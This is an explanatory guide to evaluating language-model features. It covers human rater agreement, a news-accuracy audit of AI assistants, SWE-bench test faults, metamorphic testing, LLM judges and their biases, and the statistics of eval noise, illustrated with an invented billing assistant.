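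Overall agreement scores can hide disagreement on individual items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted the items in three benchmarks by how much the human raters agreed. Depending on the benchmark and criterion, raters reached only partial consensus on 29% to 60% of items and low consensus on 3% to 50%. Together, these two groups made up more than a third of the items for every criterion.

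Voting is the wrong way to settle questions of fact, such as what the refund policy says, because the team can look up the answer. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose each of three raters has a 40% chance of noticing a false refund rule, independently of the others. A majority vote would catch 35% of the false rules, fewer than one rater would catch alone. If the team instead checked every reply that at least one rater had failed, it would catch 78%. The team would also have to look up the policy for about 59 of every 1,000 sound replies if each rater wrongly fails 2% of them. The gain would be smaller if all three raters tend to miss the same subtle errors.

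### Experts and crowds

Machine translation is an early example of how much the choice of rater matters. In 2018, researchers claimed that machine translation of Chinese news into English had matched human work. Freitag and colleagues later regraded translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. Crowd workers and professional translators scored a mix of human and machine translations on the same scale from 0 to 6, and a separate group of professionals marked errors.

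| Chinese to English (selected) | Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human translation B | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |
| Online-B (machine) | 4.83 | 3.89 | 5.85 |

The crowd workers ranked a machine translation first and human translation B seventh out of ten. Both groups of professionals ranked the two human translations highest. In the competition's own evaluation, where crowd workers compared each text with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original, translation B had ranked last of nine.

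Each segment got one crowd rating but three professional ones, so the crowd's ranking was noisier, but noise probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. For English to German, the researchers included a human translation that linguists had deliberately reworded to be less literal. The professionals ranked it above all the machine translations, while the crowd workers ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

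The professionals mostly ranked the systems the same way in both formats, but their ratings of individual segments matched much less closely. A scale may therefore be enough for ranking systems, but a team that wants to find bad answers has more reason to ask raters to mark errors.

Machine translation has changed a lot since then, but newer studies of other tasks also find gaps between crowds and experts. Kumar and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.17 between how much experts agreed with each other on a question and how much crowd workers agreed with the experts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers with three human coders on 20 texts from each of 14 papers and found an average alpha of 0.199. Language models came closer to the coders than crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 papers.

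Crowd ratings can also fail to separate one quality from another. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared crowd and expert ratings of summaries. Agreement between the two groups, measured by alpha, was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, −0.35 for consistency with the source and −0.39 for fluency. The crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion, whereas the experts' most common score varied by criterion. The negative values don't necessarily mean that the groups had opposite tastes, because alpha would also be negative if experts gave nearly every summary a 5 for fluency and the crowd gave nearly every summary a 4. Still, such ratings would tell a team very little about whether to choose a more fluent version or a more accurate one.

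False answers from language-model features are often well written, which can make them hard for non-experts to catch. Freitag and colleagues cite earlier research in which crowd workers accepted subtle translation errors more readily than professionals did. Similarly, a rater who doesn't know a company's refund policy may miss the wrong refund period in a smooth reply.

The effect of length on ratings probably depends on the rating format. When raters choose between two answers, the longer one may win because it looks thorough. When raters mark errors, a longer answer gives them more to find, and Freitag and colleagues limited raters to five errors per segment to reduce this effect. The billing team can measure the effect by writing a short and a long version of each reply, with the same facts and mistakes, and giving the two versions to different raters. If the long versions pass more often,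 the raters are rewarding length. Users also tend to like replies that agree with them, so the team could run a similar test for agreement with the customer.

Still, experts are not the right raters for every rubric item. An experienced billing agent can better judge whether a refund rule is correct, but customers know better whether they understood the explanation.

### An audit of AI assistants' news answers

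A large recent example of expert rating is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audiences' real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and were asked in 14 languages. Each prompt included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

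The organisers removed the assistants' names, and 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers. They looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising (adding a slant that the cited source didn't have) and missing context. For each criterion they recorded no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". A significant accuracy issue was one that could materially mislead the reader. The journalists received written and video briefings with examples showing the difference between "some" and "significant".

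They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. The choice between those two figures is a choice about severity, and the choice of criteria matters just as much:

| Share of answers with significant issues | Any criterion | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
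| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the best result on factual accuracy. Sourcing caused most of the difference, because Gemini often credited claims to a broadcaster without a link that supported them. The accuracy column leaves out a separate question about direct quotations, on which Gemini did worst. Someone who wants to verify the news could reasonably rank the four assistants differently from someone who only wants the right answer.

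The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so wide a spread. The EBU and BBC warn against using the figures to compare countries. Assistants may perform worse in some languages or find fewer usable sources, and the broadcasters may have applied the scale differently despite the briefings. If journalists from two of the English-language broadcasters graded the same answers, the results would help show how much of the spread comes from the raters.

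Project teams rechecked every significant issue that the journalists reported. These checks could remove false alarms but were much less likely to find problems the journalists had missed. The raters' profession also affected what counted as a problem. The Dutch broadcaster NOS/NPO objected when ChatGPT wrote of "positive steps" against climate change, because readers might attribute that judgement to NOS. Many readers would probably see nothing wrong with it. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want AI companies to treat their journalism differently. Hiding the assistants' names keeps raters from favouring one of the four, but raters could still be strict with all of them.

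Only the BBC had graded answers in an earlier round, and the share of answers its journalists found to have significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. Using journalists from one broadcaster both times reduces the problem of differing standards. But the second round's questions had to be chosen further in advance, so they probably covered fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier questions.

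EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the press release for the audit, said the organisers were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures, although the products they describe had been updated several times by then. Grading by hand is so slow that the results of an audit this large can be out of date soon after they appear.

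## Automating the grading: code checks, related inputs and model judges

A team that changes its prompt several times a week can't ask people to grade hundreds of replies after every change. Software can do part of the grading, and it makes sense to give each rubric item to the cheapest grader that can handle it, which is ordinary code when code is enough.

### Code checks and the valid answers they reject

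Code can check anything about a reply that has a definite form. For the invented billing assistant, a few lines can confirm that a reply isn't empty, stays under 150 words and links to a page that exists. If the assistant can cancel subscriptions, code can also check the account afterwards to confirm that the plan has ended. This may be the most valuable check, because a customer who reads "I've cancelled your plan" has no reason to suspect that nothing happened.

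Code works less well when a check depends on meaning. Suppose the team tries to catch false refund periods by failing every reply about refunds that lacks the words "14 days". The check would reject "two weeks" and "until the 19th", which can both be correct. It would also accept "14 days, or 30 if you pay yearly", which is false under the invented policy.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, had this weakness. Each problem comes from an issue reported in an open-source project. A model reads the report and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in the tests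 or description for 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a valid fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug, but the original fix repaired three, and the tests checked all three.

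OpenAI chose problems that were hard for o3, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole set. But even if all the other problems were sound, about 82 of the 500 would be faulty, although three experts had independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI included it. The faults also favour models that were trained on the solutions, since those models may have learned the unstated details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

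Unless the billing team reads a sample of the replies its code rejects, it may tune the prompt until the assistant writes "14 days" in every reply, even when the customer didn't ask.

### Asking related questions

Metamorphic testing can find some faults when nobody has written down the right answer. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. Terragni traces the method to a 1998 report by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, and illustrates it with squaring. A tester who doesn't know the square of a number can still check that the number and its negative give the same result.

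*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides metamorphic testing into four steps: choose an input, transform it, run the system on both versions, and compare the outputs. A metamorphic relation is a rule that the two outputs must satisfy if both are correct. Breaking it therefore reveals a fault, but two wrong outputs can also satisfy it.

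Suppose a customer of the invented billing company asks, "Can I get a refund for a charge from 20 days ago?" The tester adds a second version, "can i get my money back, you charged me 20 days ago??" Both should get the same yes or no. The correct answer is no, because the policy allows 14 days, but the test doesn't use that information. The table shows the four possible outcomes and the share of each in an experiment from *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025).

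| Reply to the original (invented) | Reply to the rewording (invented) | Test result | Matching outcome in the experiment | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Pass | Original answer right, relation holds | 53% |
| Yes | Yes | Pass | Original answer wrong, relation holds | 27% |
| No | Yes | Fail | Original answer right, relation broken | 11% |
| Yes | No | Fail | Original answer wrong, relation broken | 10% |

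The experiment ran 561,267 test groups, each containing an original input and one or more altered versions. It covered 36 relations, three models (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2) and four tasks, such as answering questions about a passage and rating how positive a text is. The inputs came from datasets with stored answers, so the researchers could see which errors the relations had missed. The models broke a relation in 18% of groups on average, but the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

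The 27% is the method's main weakness. When the original answer was wrong, the relation still held nearly three quarters of the time. Part of this comes from a task in which the models named the relationship between two people or things, where several names can be right but the comparison accepted only one. On the other three tasks, the share of undetected wrong answers was between 13% and 23%. Wrong answers go undetected because a model that gets a question wrong will often get the rewording wrong in the same way. If the billing assistant consistently gives the refund period as 30 days, rewording the question won't expose the error.

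A different relation can help a little. If the assistant refuses a refund for a charge made 20 days ago, it should also refuse one for a charge made 25 days ago, however long the refund window is. Checking this would catch an assistant that contradicts itself about dates, but one that always applies a 30-day limit would still pass, even if the policy sets a different limit.

Metamorphic tests also raise false alarms. The researchers read more than 900 broken relations and judged that 62% showed a real fault. In some of the false alarms, the alteration had changed the question too much, as when a program that adds spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul". In others, the software that compared the answers failed to recognise that two differently worded answers both meant "unknown". Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, put the false-alarm rate at 0% to 70%, depending on the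 relation and the task. In one real fault they describe, extra spaces in a question about glaciers changed GPT-4o's answer from "unknown", which was right given the supplied passage, to "cirque".

Chance also explains some of the failures. When the researchers reran 99,099 failed groups until each had ten runs, 62% failed at least six times and 28% failed every time. Newer models would probably give different rates.

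Terragni suggests starting with five to ten relations and tracking the failure rate as the model or prompt changes. This seems the best use of the method, because false alarms matter less when the team runs the same questions each time and looks for a jump in failures.

### Building a model judge and checking it

An LLM judge can recognise that "two weeks" means 14 days. For the invented billing assistant, the judge's prompt would contain one rubric item, a passing and a failing example for that item, the refund policy, the customer's record, the question and the reply. The judge would give a short reason followed by "pass" or "fail". It needs the policy and the record for the same reason human raters do. Grading one rubric item at a time costs more but makes the judge's mistakes easier to trace.

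To check the judge, the team has people grade a sample of replies and runs the judge on the same sample. The sample should exclude replies that the team used to tune the judge's prompt, for the same reason that the team holds out cases when tuning the assistant. Sensitivity is the share of bad replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. If the judge flags 90 of 100 bad replies and passes 95 of 100 good ones, its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95.

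As with human raters, a high rate of agreement can be misleading. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges with human labels on three public test sets. On MT-Bench, which contains people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. Judges that did well on one set also didn't reliably do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on objective correctness. A team therefore has to check a judge on replies from the team's own feature, whatever the judge's published scores.

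### What sways a judge

Model judges can respond to things that have nothing to do with quality. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, describe a good way to measure this. They take two answers, one known to be better, and change a detail that should not affect the verdict. They then count how many verdicts change and subtract the number that change when the judge receives the same prompt twice.

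A judge comparing two answers may favour the one in a particular position. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, but Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.5. Both biased judges also gave highly repeatable verdicts, so repeating the same comparisons would not have revealed the bias. The problem seems to be shrinking. Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 judges they tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. Running each comparison in both orders is still an inexpensive precaution.

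The evidence on length is less consistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a test of five models, found that most favoured longer answers while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete. Lukassen and colleagues point out that padding may look either thorough or long-winded, so they tested it on both the better and the worse answer. A judge that marks padding down may be right, because padding can make an answer worse. The billing team's own reader, for example, marked down a reply that put three paragraphs of praise before the right steps.

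A judge may also favour its own answers. This is hard to measure because those answers might be better. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing a judge's scores for its own and other models' answers can produce false evidence of bias if the comparison doesn't account for quality. To account for quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of the same answers.

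*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) holds the answer fixed in a similar way, using medical questions and a panel of other models. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the panel did. Showing judges which model wrote each answer made the effect slightly smaller, by about 8%, so hiding the names was little help. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the effect. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own answers. If the billing team is choosing between models from two companies, a judge from a third company is the safer choice.

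Cheaper judges may be more biased. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. These models cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges, but a typical one's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone.

### Correcting the score for the judge's errors

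Even a judge with none of these biases makes mistakes, and they distort the failure rate. Let $f$ be the true share of bad replies and $r$ the share that the judge flags. The judge correctly flags some bad replies and wrongly flags some good ones:

$$r = f \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-f)\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

Collecting the terms that contain $f$ gives

$$r = f\,(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) + (1 - \text{specificity}),$$

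and solving for $f$ gives the correction:

$$f = \frac{r + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The invented candidate's true failure rate is 8%. Out of 1,000 replies, 80 are bad and the judge flags 72 of them. It also flags 46 of the 920 good ones, which makes 118 flags, or 11.8%. The team sees only the 11.8%, but it can recover the true rate:

$$\frac{0.118 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.068}{0.85} = 8\%$$

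Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

The correction adds uncertainty. Dividing by 0.85 magnifies any random error in the 11.8%, and with a worse judge, whose sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.3, the error would more than triple. The team also has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited sample. If the judge's specificity is really 0.93, the same 11.8% means a true failure rate of 5.8%, and if it is 0.97, the true rate is 10.1%. That range is wider than the difference between the current version and the candidate.

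With 1,000 judged replies and human labels for 100 good and 100 bad ones, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. Labelling more good replies and fewer bad ones would narrow it a little, since most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's specificity. But if people graded 200 random replies and the team ignored the judge, the margin would be just under 4 points. Lee and colleagues found something similar with real judges. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, none of the seven judges they examined did better than using the same number of human labels directly, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier test set.

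The main statistical reason to use a judge is that the team can label one sample and reuse it for many later versions. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the true failure rate changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't, which is a strong assumption. Suppose the candidate version in the invented example makes more fluent mistakes than the old version, and the judge catches only 60% of them. The judge would flag 9.4% of replies, and the team, still using a sensitivity of 0.90, would report a failure rate of 5.2% when the true rate is 8%.

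*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case in which a model judge ranked two models in the wrong order and correcting for its errors made the estimate worse. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts on both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 at about 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful.

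Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making a weaker claim when those rates are high or differ between models. The billing team would therefore need to label some replies from every serious candidate by hand, which gives up part of the saving from using a judge.

Rare failures are even harder to measure with a model judge. Suppose a judge checks only for false refund and cancellation rules, with the same sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95. The candidate states false rules in eight of every 1,000 replies, twice as often as the current version, but the share of replies flagged would rise only from 5.3% to 5.7% because most flags are false alarms. The judge is more useful for selecting replies for a person to check. Someone who compared the roughly 57 flagged replies in every 1,000 with the policy would find about seven of the candidate's eight serious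 failures.

### How LinkedIn built its judge

Deciding what a judge should enforce may be most of the work of building a good one. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn did this for its job and people search. The system consists of a written policy that serves as the rubric, a few hundred precedents (search results graded by experts from the product team), and an LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, that applies the policy.

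Under the policy, each aspect of a result gets its own grade from 0 to 4, and the final score combines the grades with weights. In people search, for example, an exact match on location gets 4, a nearby suburb 3, the same region 2, and no meaningful match 0. Separate grades show why a result scored badly. In one example, someone searches for administrative assistant jobs in New York. A posting has New York in its heading, but its description requires a move to Florida. The judge gives 0 for location and 1 for the role, and the final score is 0.

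LinkedIn doesn't treat the experts' grades as the fixed truth. Corrections come from four directions:

- An expert objects that the policy requires the wrong grade. The policy for job search once compared job titles, until experts noticed that identical titles can involve different work. It now compares responsibilities.
- Two experts disagree. They had graded seniority by counting levels, but found that job seekers treat a step down as disqualifying and a step up as less of a problem, so the team rewrote the rule.
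- The judge disagrees with a precedent. Experts read its reasoning and sometimes find that they had overlooked something, such as an old job far down a long profile.
- The judge applies a rule erratically. The policy had called for the most favourable reading of ambiguous searches such as "Spencer Construction", which could be a company or a builder called Spencer. The judge was too generous, so the team changed the rule to the most likely reading.

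For people search, agreement between the judge and the precedents rose with each round:

| Change | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.67 |
| Corrected human grading errors that the judge had exposed | 0.71 |
| Clarified the rule on people's names after experts disagreed | 0.73 |
| Clarified the rule on industries after the judge invented information | 0.75 |
| Standardised the scores for "non-human" profiles | 0.77 |

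Two experts agreed at 0.83, so the judge came fairly close to the practical limit. But the rise probably overstates how much the judge itself improved, because the biggest single gain came from changing the human grades, and the team measured agreement on the same precedents it was revising. Reviewing disagreements also can't reveal errors that the judge and the experts share. A new set of graded results, kept out of the revisions, would give a better estimate.

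The o3 judge was too slow and expensive for millions of results, so LinkedIn trained a small open model with 8 billion parameters to imitate it. The o3 judge graded 312,000 examples from real searches and from the more ambitious ones LinkedIn wanted to support. The team added examples with scores from 0 to 3 because the small model would otherwise have tended to give high grades. In early versions, the team adjusted only a small part of the model, but retraining all of it gave more stable agreement. The final version reached a kappa of 0.73 with the human grades for people search and 0.72 for job search.

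The small model costs 92 times less to run than the o3 judge and at least 154 times less than human graders, assuming the lowest possible crowd-work pay. By that estimate, the o3 judge alone would have saved about 40% of the cost of human grading, so most of the saving came from the small model. The small model can grade tens of millions of results a day, but it was trained on the o3 judge's grades, including the wrong ones. When the policy changes, LinkedIn can update the precedents within hours, but the small model would presumably need new training examples as well.

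Le and colleagues also keep numbered versions of the policy, so that nobody mistakes the effect of a stricter rule for a regression.

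## Reading the score: noise, repeated runs and rare failures

A score can change when the feature hasn't, whether because of a stricter rubric or just by chance. Suppose the invented billing team draws 200 random questions from its traffic, runs both versions on them once and has people grade the replies. The candidate passes 184 (92%) and the current version passes 180 (90%). These scores happen to match the true rates, but a different 200 questions would probably have given different scores.

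### The margin of error around one score

A confidence interval is a range of true pass rates that fit the observed score reasonably well. If the method works as intended, 95% intervals contain the true rate in 95% of evals. The simplest method starts from the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true rate:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the observed pass rate and $n$ is the number of cases. The candidate's standard error is 1.9 points, so an interval of 1.96 standard errors either way runs from 88.2% to 95.8%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method and suggests that developers publish the standard error with every score.

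The method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many evals are too small for this. For example, if a model passes 20 cases out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were certainly 100%. They also simulated thousands of evals with known true rates. With 100 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they contained it less often in smaller evals.

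They recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 20 passes out of 20, this method gives 83.9% to 100%. The candidate's interval is 87.4% to 95.0%, and the current version's is 85.1% to 93.4%. With 200 cases and a pass rate of 92%, the two methods differ by less than a percentage point, so the criticism matters most for small evals and for rates close to 100% or 0%, including rates of serious failures.

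### Which cases, and which outputs

The team's score depends on which 200 questions it drew and on which reply the model happened to give to each. Two invented assistants, both with a true pass rate of 90%, show why the difference matters:

| Invented assistant, 200 random cases | Standard error, one run per case | Standard error, five runs per case | Chance that a random question passes five runs in a row |
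|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every question 90% of the time | 2.1 points | 0.9 points | 59% |
| Always passes 90% of questions and always fails the rest | 2.1 points | 2.1 points | 90% |

The first assistant's score varies only because its outputs do, so repeated runs help. The second always gives the same result on the same question, so only more questions help. Real features fall somewhere in between. Miller writes the variance of the score, which is the square of its standard error, as

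$$\frac{V_{\text{cases}} + V_{\text{outputs}}/K}{n}$$

where $K$ is the number of runs per case, $V_{\text{cases}}$ measures how much pass rates differ between cases, and $V_{\text{outputs}}$ measures how much the result of one case varies between runs. If the cases' pass rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, $V_{\text{cases}}$ is 1/12 and $V_{\text{outputs}}$ is 1/6. Two runs per case then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Running 200 cases five times is therefore not the same as running 1,000 cases. The team should average the five results for each case first and then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages.

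Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise. Suppose the cases above are true-or-false questions that the model answers with a single token. At temperature zero, each case's pass rate becomes either 0% or 100%. $V_{\text{outputs}}$ falls to zero, but $V_{\text{cases}}$ rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which was the total before. A single run is therefore as noisy as before, and extra runs no longer reduce the noise.

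A different temperature can also change the quality being measured. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents, models that work through a task in many steps, on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. With one set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

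Both invented assistants in the table score 90%, but they would need different fixes. The first can fail on any question. If five customers ask it the same thing, there is a 41% chance that at least one gets a bad answer. The second always gets the same questions wrong, and the team can find them by running each case once.

Researchers use two measures to separate these situations. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. With another set of tools, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If every problem had been equally hard, the figures for five attempts would have been about 88% and 0.5%, so the model must solve some problems almost every time and others almost never.

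Pass@k suits a programmer who can test five solutions and keep one that works. A customer with a billing question gets one reply and usually can't check it, so pass^k is more relevant for common questions about refunds.

Scores can vary widely between runs when a task has many steps. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, describes a task on which one Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. The paper uses this task to illustrate the problem, so the gap may be larger than usual.

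### Comparing two versions case by case

The billing team's real question is whether the candidate is better than the current version. If the two versions had answered different questions, the 95% interval for the two-point gain would run from −3.6 to +7.6 points. But they answered the same 200, and a question that is hard for one version is often hard for the other. Comparing the results case by case removes much of that shared difficulty:

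| Invented results | Current version passes | Current version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate passes | 176 | 8 |
| Candidate fails | 4 | 12 |

The candidate fixes eight cases and breaks four. The other 188 don't help to show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 12 changed cases would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as eight to four, in either direction, is

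$$p = 2 \times \sum_{k=8}^{12} \binom{12}{k} \frac{1}{2^{12}} \approx 0.39$$

A gap this large would often appear by chance, so the gain is unproven. In this example the gain is real, but the eval is too small to show it. The paired comparison narrows the interval to between −1.4 and +5.4 points. The team should also read the four broken cases, because a single false refund rule among them could matter more than the overall gain.

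The number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$, at the usual 5% significance level, is

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times V_{\text{diff}}}{\delta^2}$$

where $V_{\text{diff}}$ is the variance of the difference between the two versions' results on a case. It is about 0.06 here, so the team would need roughly 1,170 cases to detect a two-point gain. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new eval, based on an example that requires 969 to detect a three-point difference. The example contains a slip, and its own inputs give about 730, but it also assumes no noise from outputs, which would push the number back up.

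Repeated runs can reduce the number of cases needed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that noise from outputs is usually larger than noise from cases once the comparison is paired. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing reduces this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaged runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. On another coding test, however, noise from cases was larger at a temperature of 0.2. The data come only from tests with right and wrong answers, so a team that grades open-ended replies should measure both kinds of noise itself.

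### Cases that resemble each other

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If the billing team had written 20 refund questions and reworded each one ten times, it would have 200 cases but much less information than 200 separate questions provide. Several replies from one conversation cause the same problem. A standard correction estimates how many independent cases a set is worth:

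$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of cases from each source, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same source. At $\rho = 0$ every case counts in full, and at $\rho = 1$ each source counts as one case.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a score varies when school maths problems are generated from shared templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

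The correlation was much weaker for SWE-bench Verified, where the sources are software projects. Forty problems from two projects gave about as much information as 26 random ones. A team therefore can't reuse a correction from someone else's eval, but it may be able to estimate one from its own earlier results. Qiu used ten earlier systems' results to predict how much a typical new system's score would vary, and the prediction was within 3% when the problems came from at least two projects. Individual systems varied more.

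### Scoring the same version repeatedly

An A/A run scores the same version two or more times with nothing changed. Any difference between the scores is noise, so any regression a rule reports is a false alarm.

*LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026) describes an experiment by the software company Verne, which ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, ten times on the same 150 maths problems at a temperature of 0.7. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and they differed by at least three points in ten of the 45 possible pairs of runs. A team that treated gaps of that size as real changes would have wrongly flagged 22% of the pairs, whereas a paired test on the individual problems flagged none.

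The paired test avoided false alarms, but with one run per version it could reliably detect only changes of about 8 points or more. Five runs lowered that threshold to 3.6 points. A team that ran its eval once after every change could therefore miss a real drop of 5 points.

Bjarnason and colleagues in effect did a much larger A/A run, testing 12 combinations of model, tools and temperature ten times each. The gap between the best and worst run of the same combination ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation, although it had narrowed the range to 0.67 points in Verne's experiment. The length of the tasks may explain the difference, because a small change early in a long coding task can send the agent to a different file. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, each version needs nine runs to detect a two-point improvement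 and 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

Even 36 runs would show only that one version is better on those 500 problems. An A/A run reuses the same cases, so it can't measure the noise from choosing them. For this reason, Wang criticises error bars based only on differences between runs. The second invented assistant, which always passes or fails the same questions, would get identical scores in every A/A run, but its score on 200 new questions could easily be two points higher or lower. If a model judge does the grading, A/A scores also vary with the judge's inconsistency, but they don't show the mistakes it makes every time.

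### What it means to see no serious failures

Suppose the people grading the candidate's 200 replies find no false refund or cancellation rules. The candidate's true rate of serious failures is 0.8%, so the chance of this is

$$(1 - 0.008)^{200} \approx 20\%$$

The current version, with a true failure rate of 0.4%, has a 45% chance of producing no failures. A clean result is therefore common for both versions and is weak evidence that either is safe.

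If a test of 200 replies shows no failures, the team can still calculate how high the failure rate might be. With a true rate of $f$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-f)^{200}$. This falls to 5% when $f$ is about 1.5%, so the team can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of replies gives roughly the same limit. At 100,000 replies a week and a 1.5% failure rate, 1,500 customers a week would receive a false rule.

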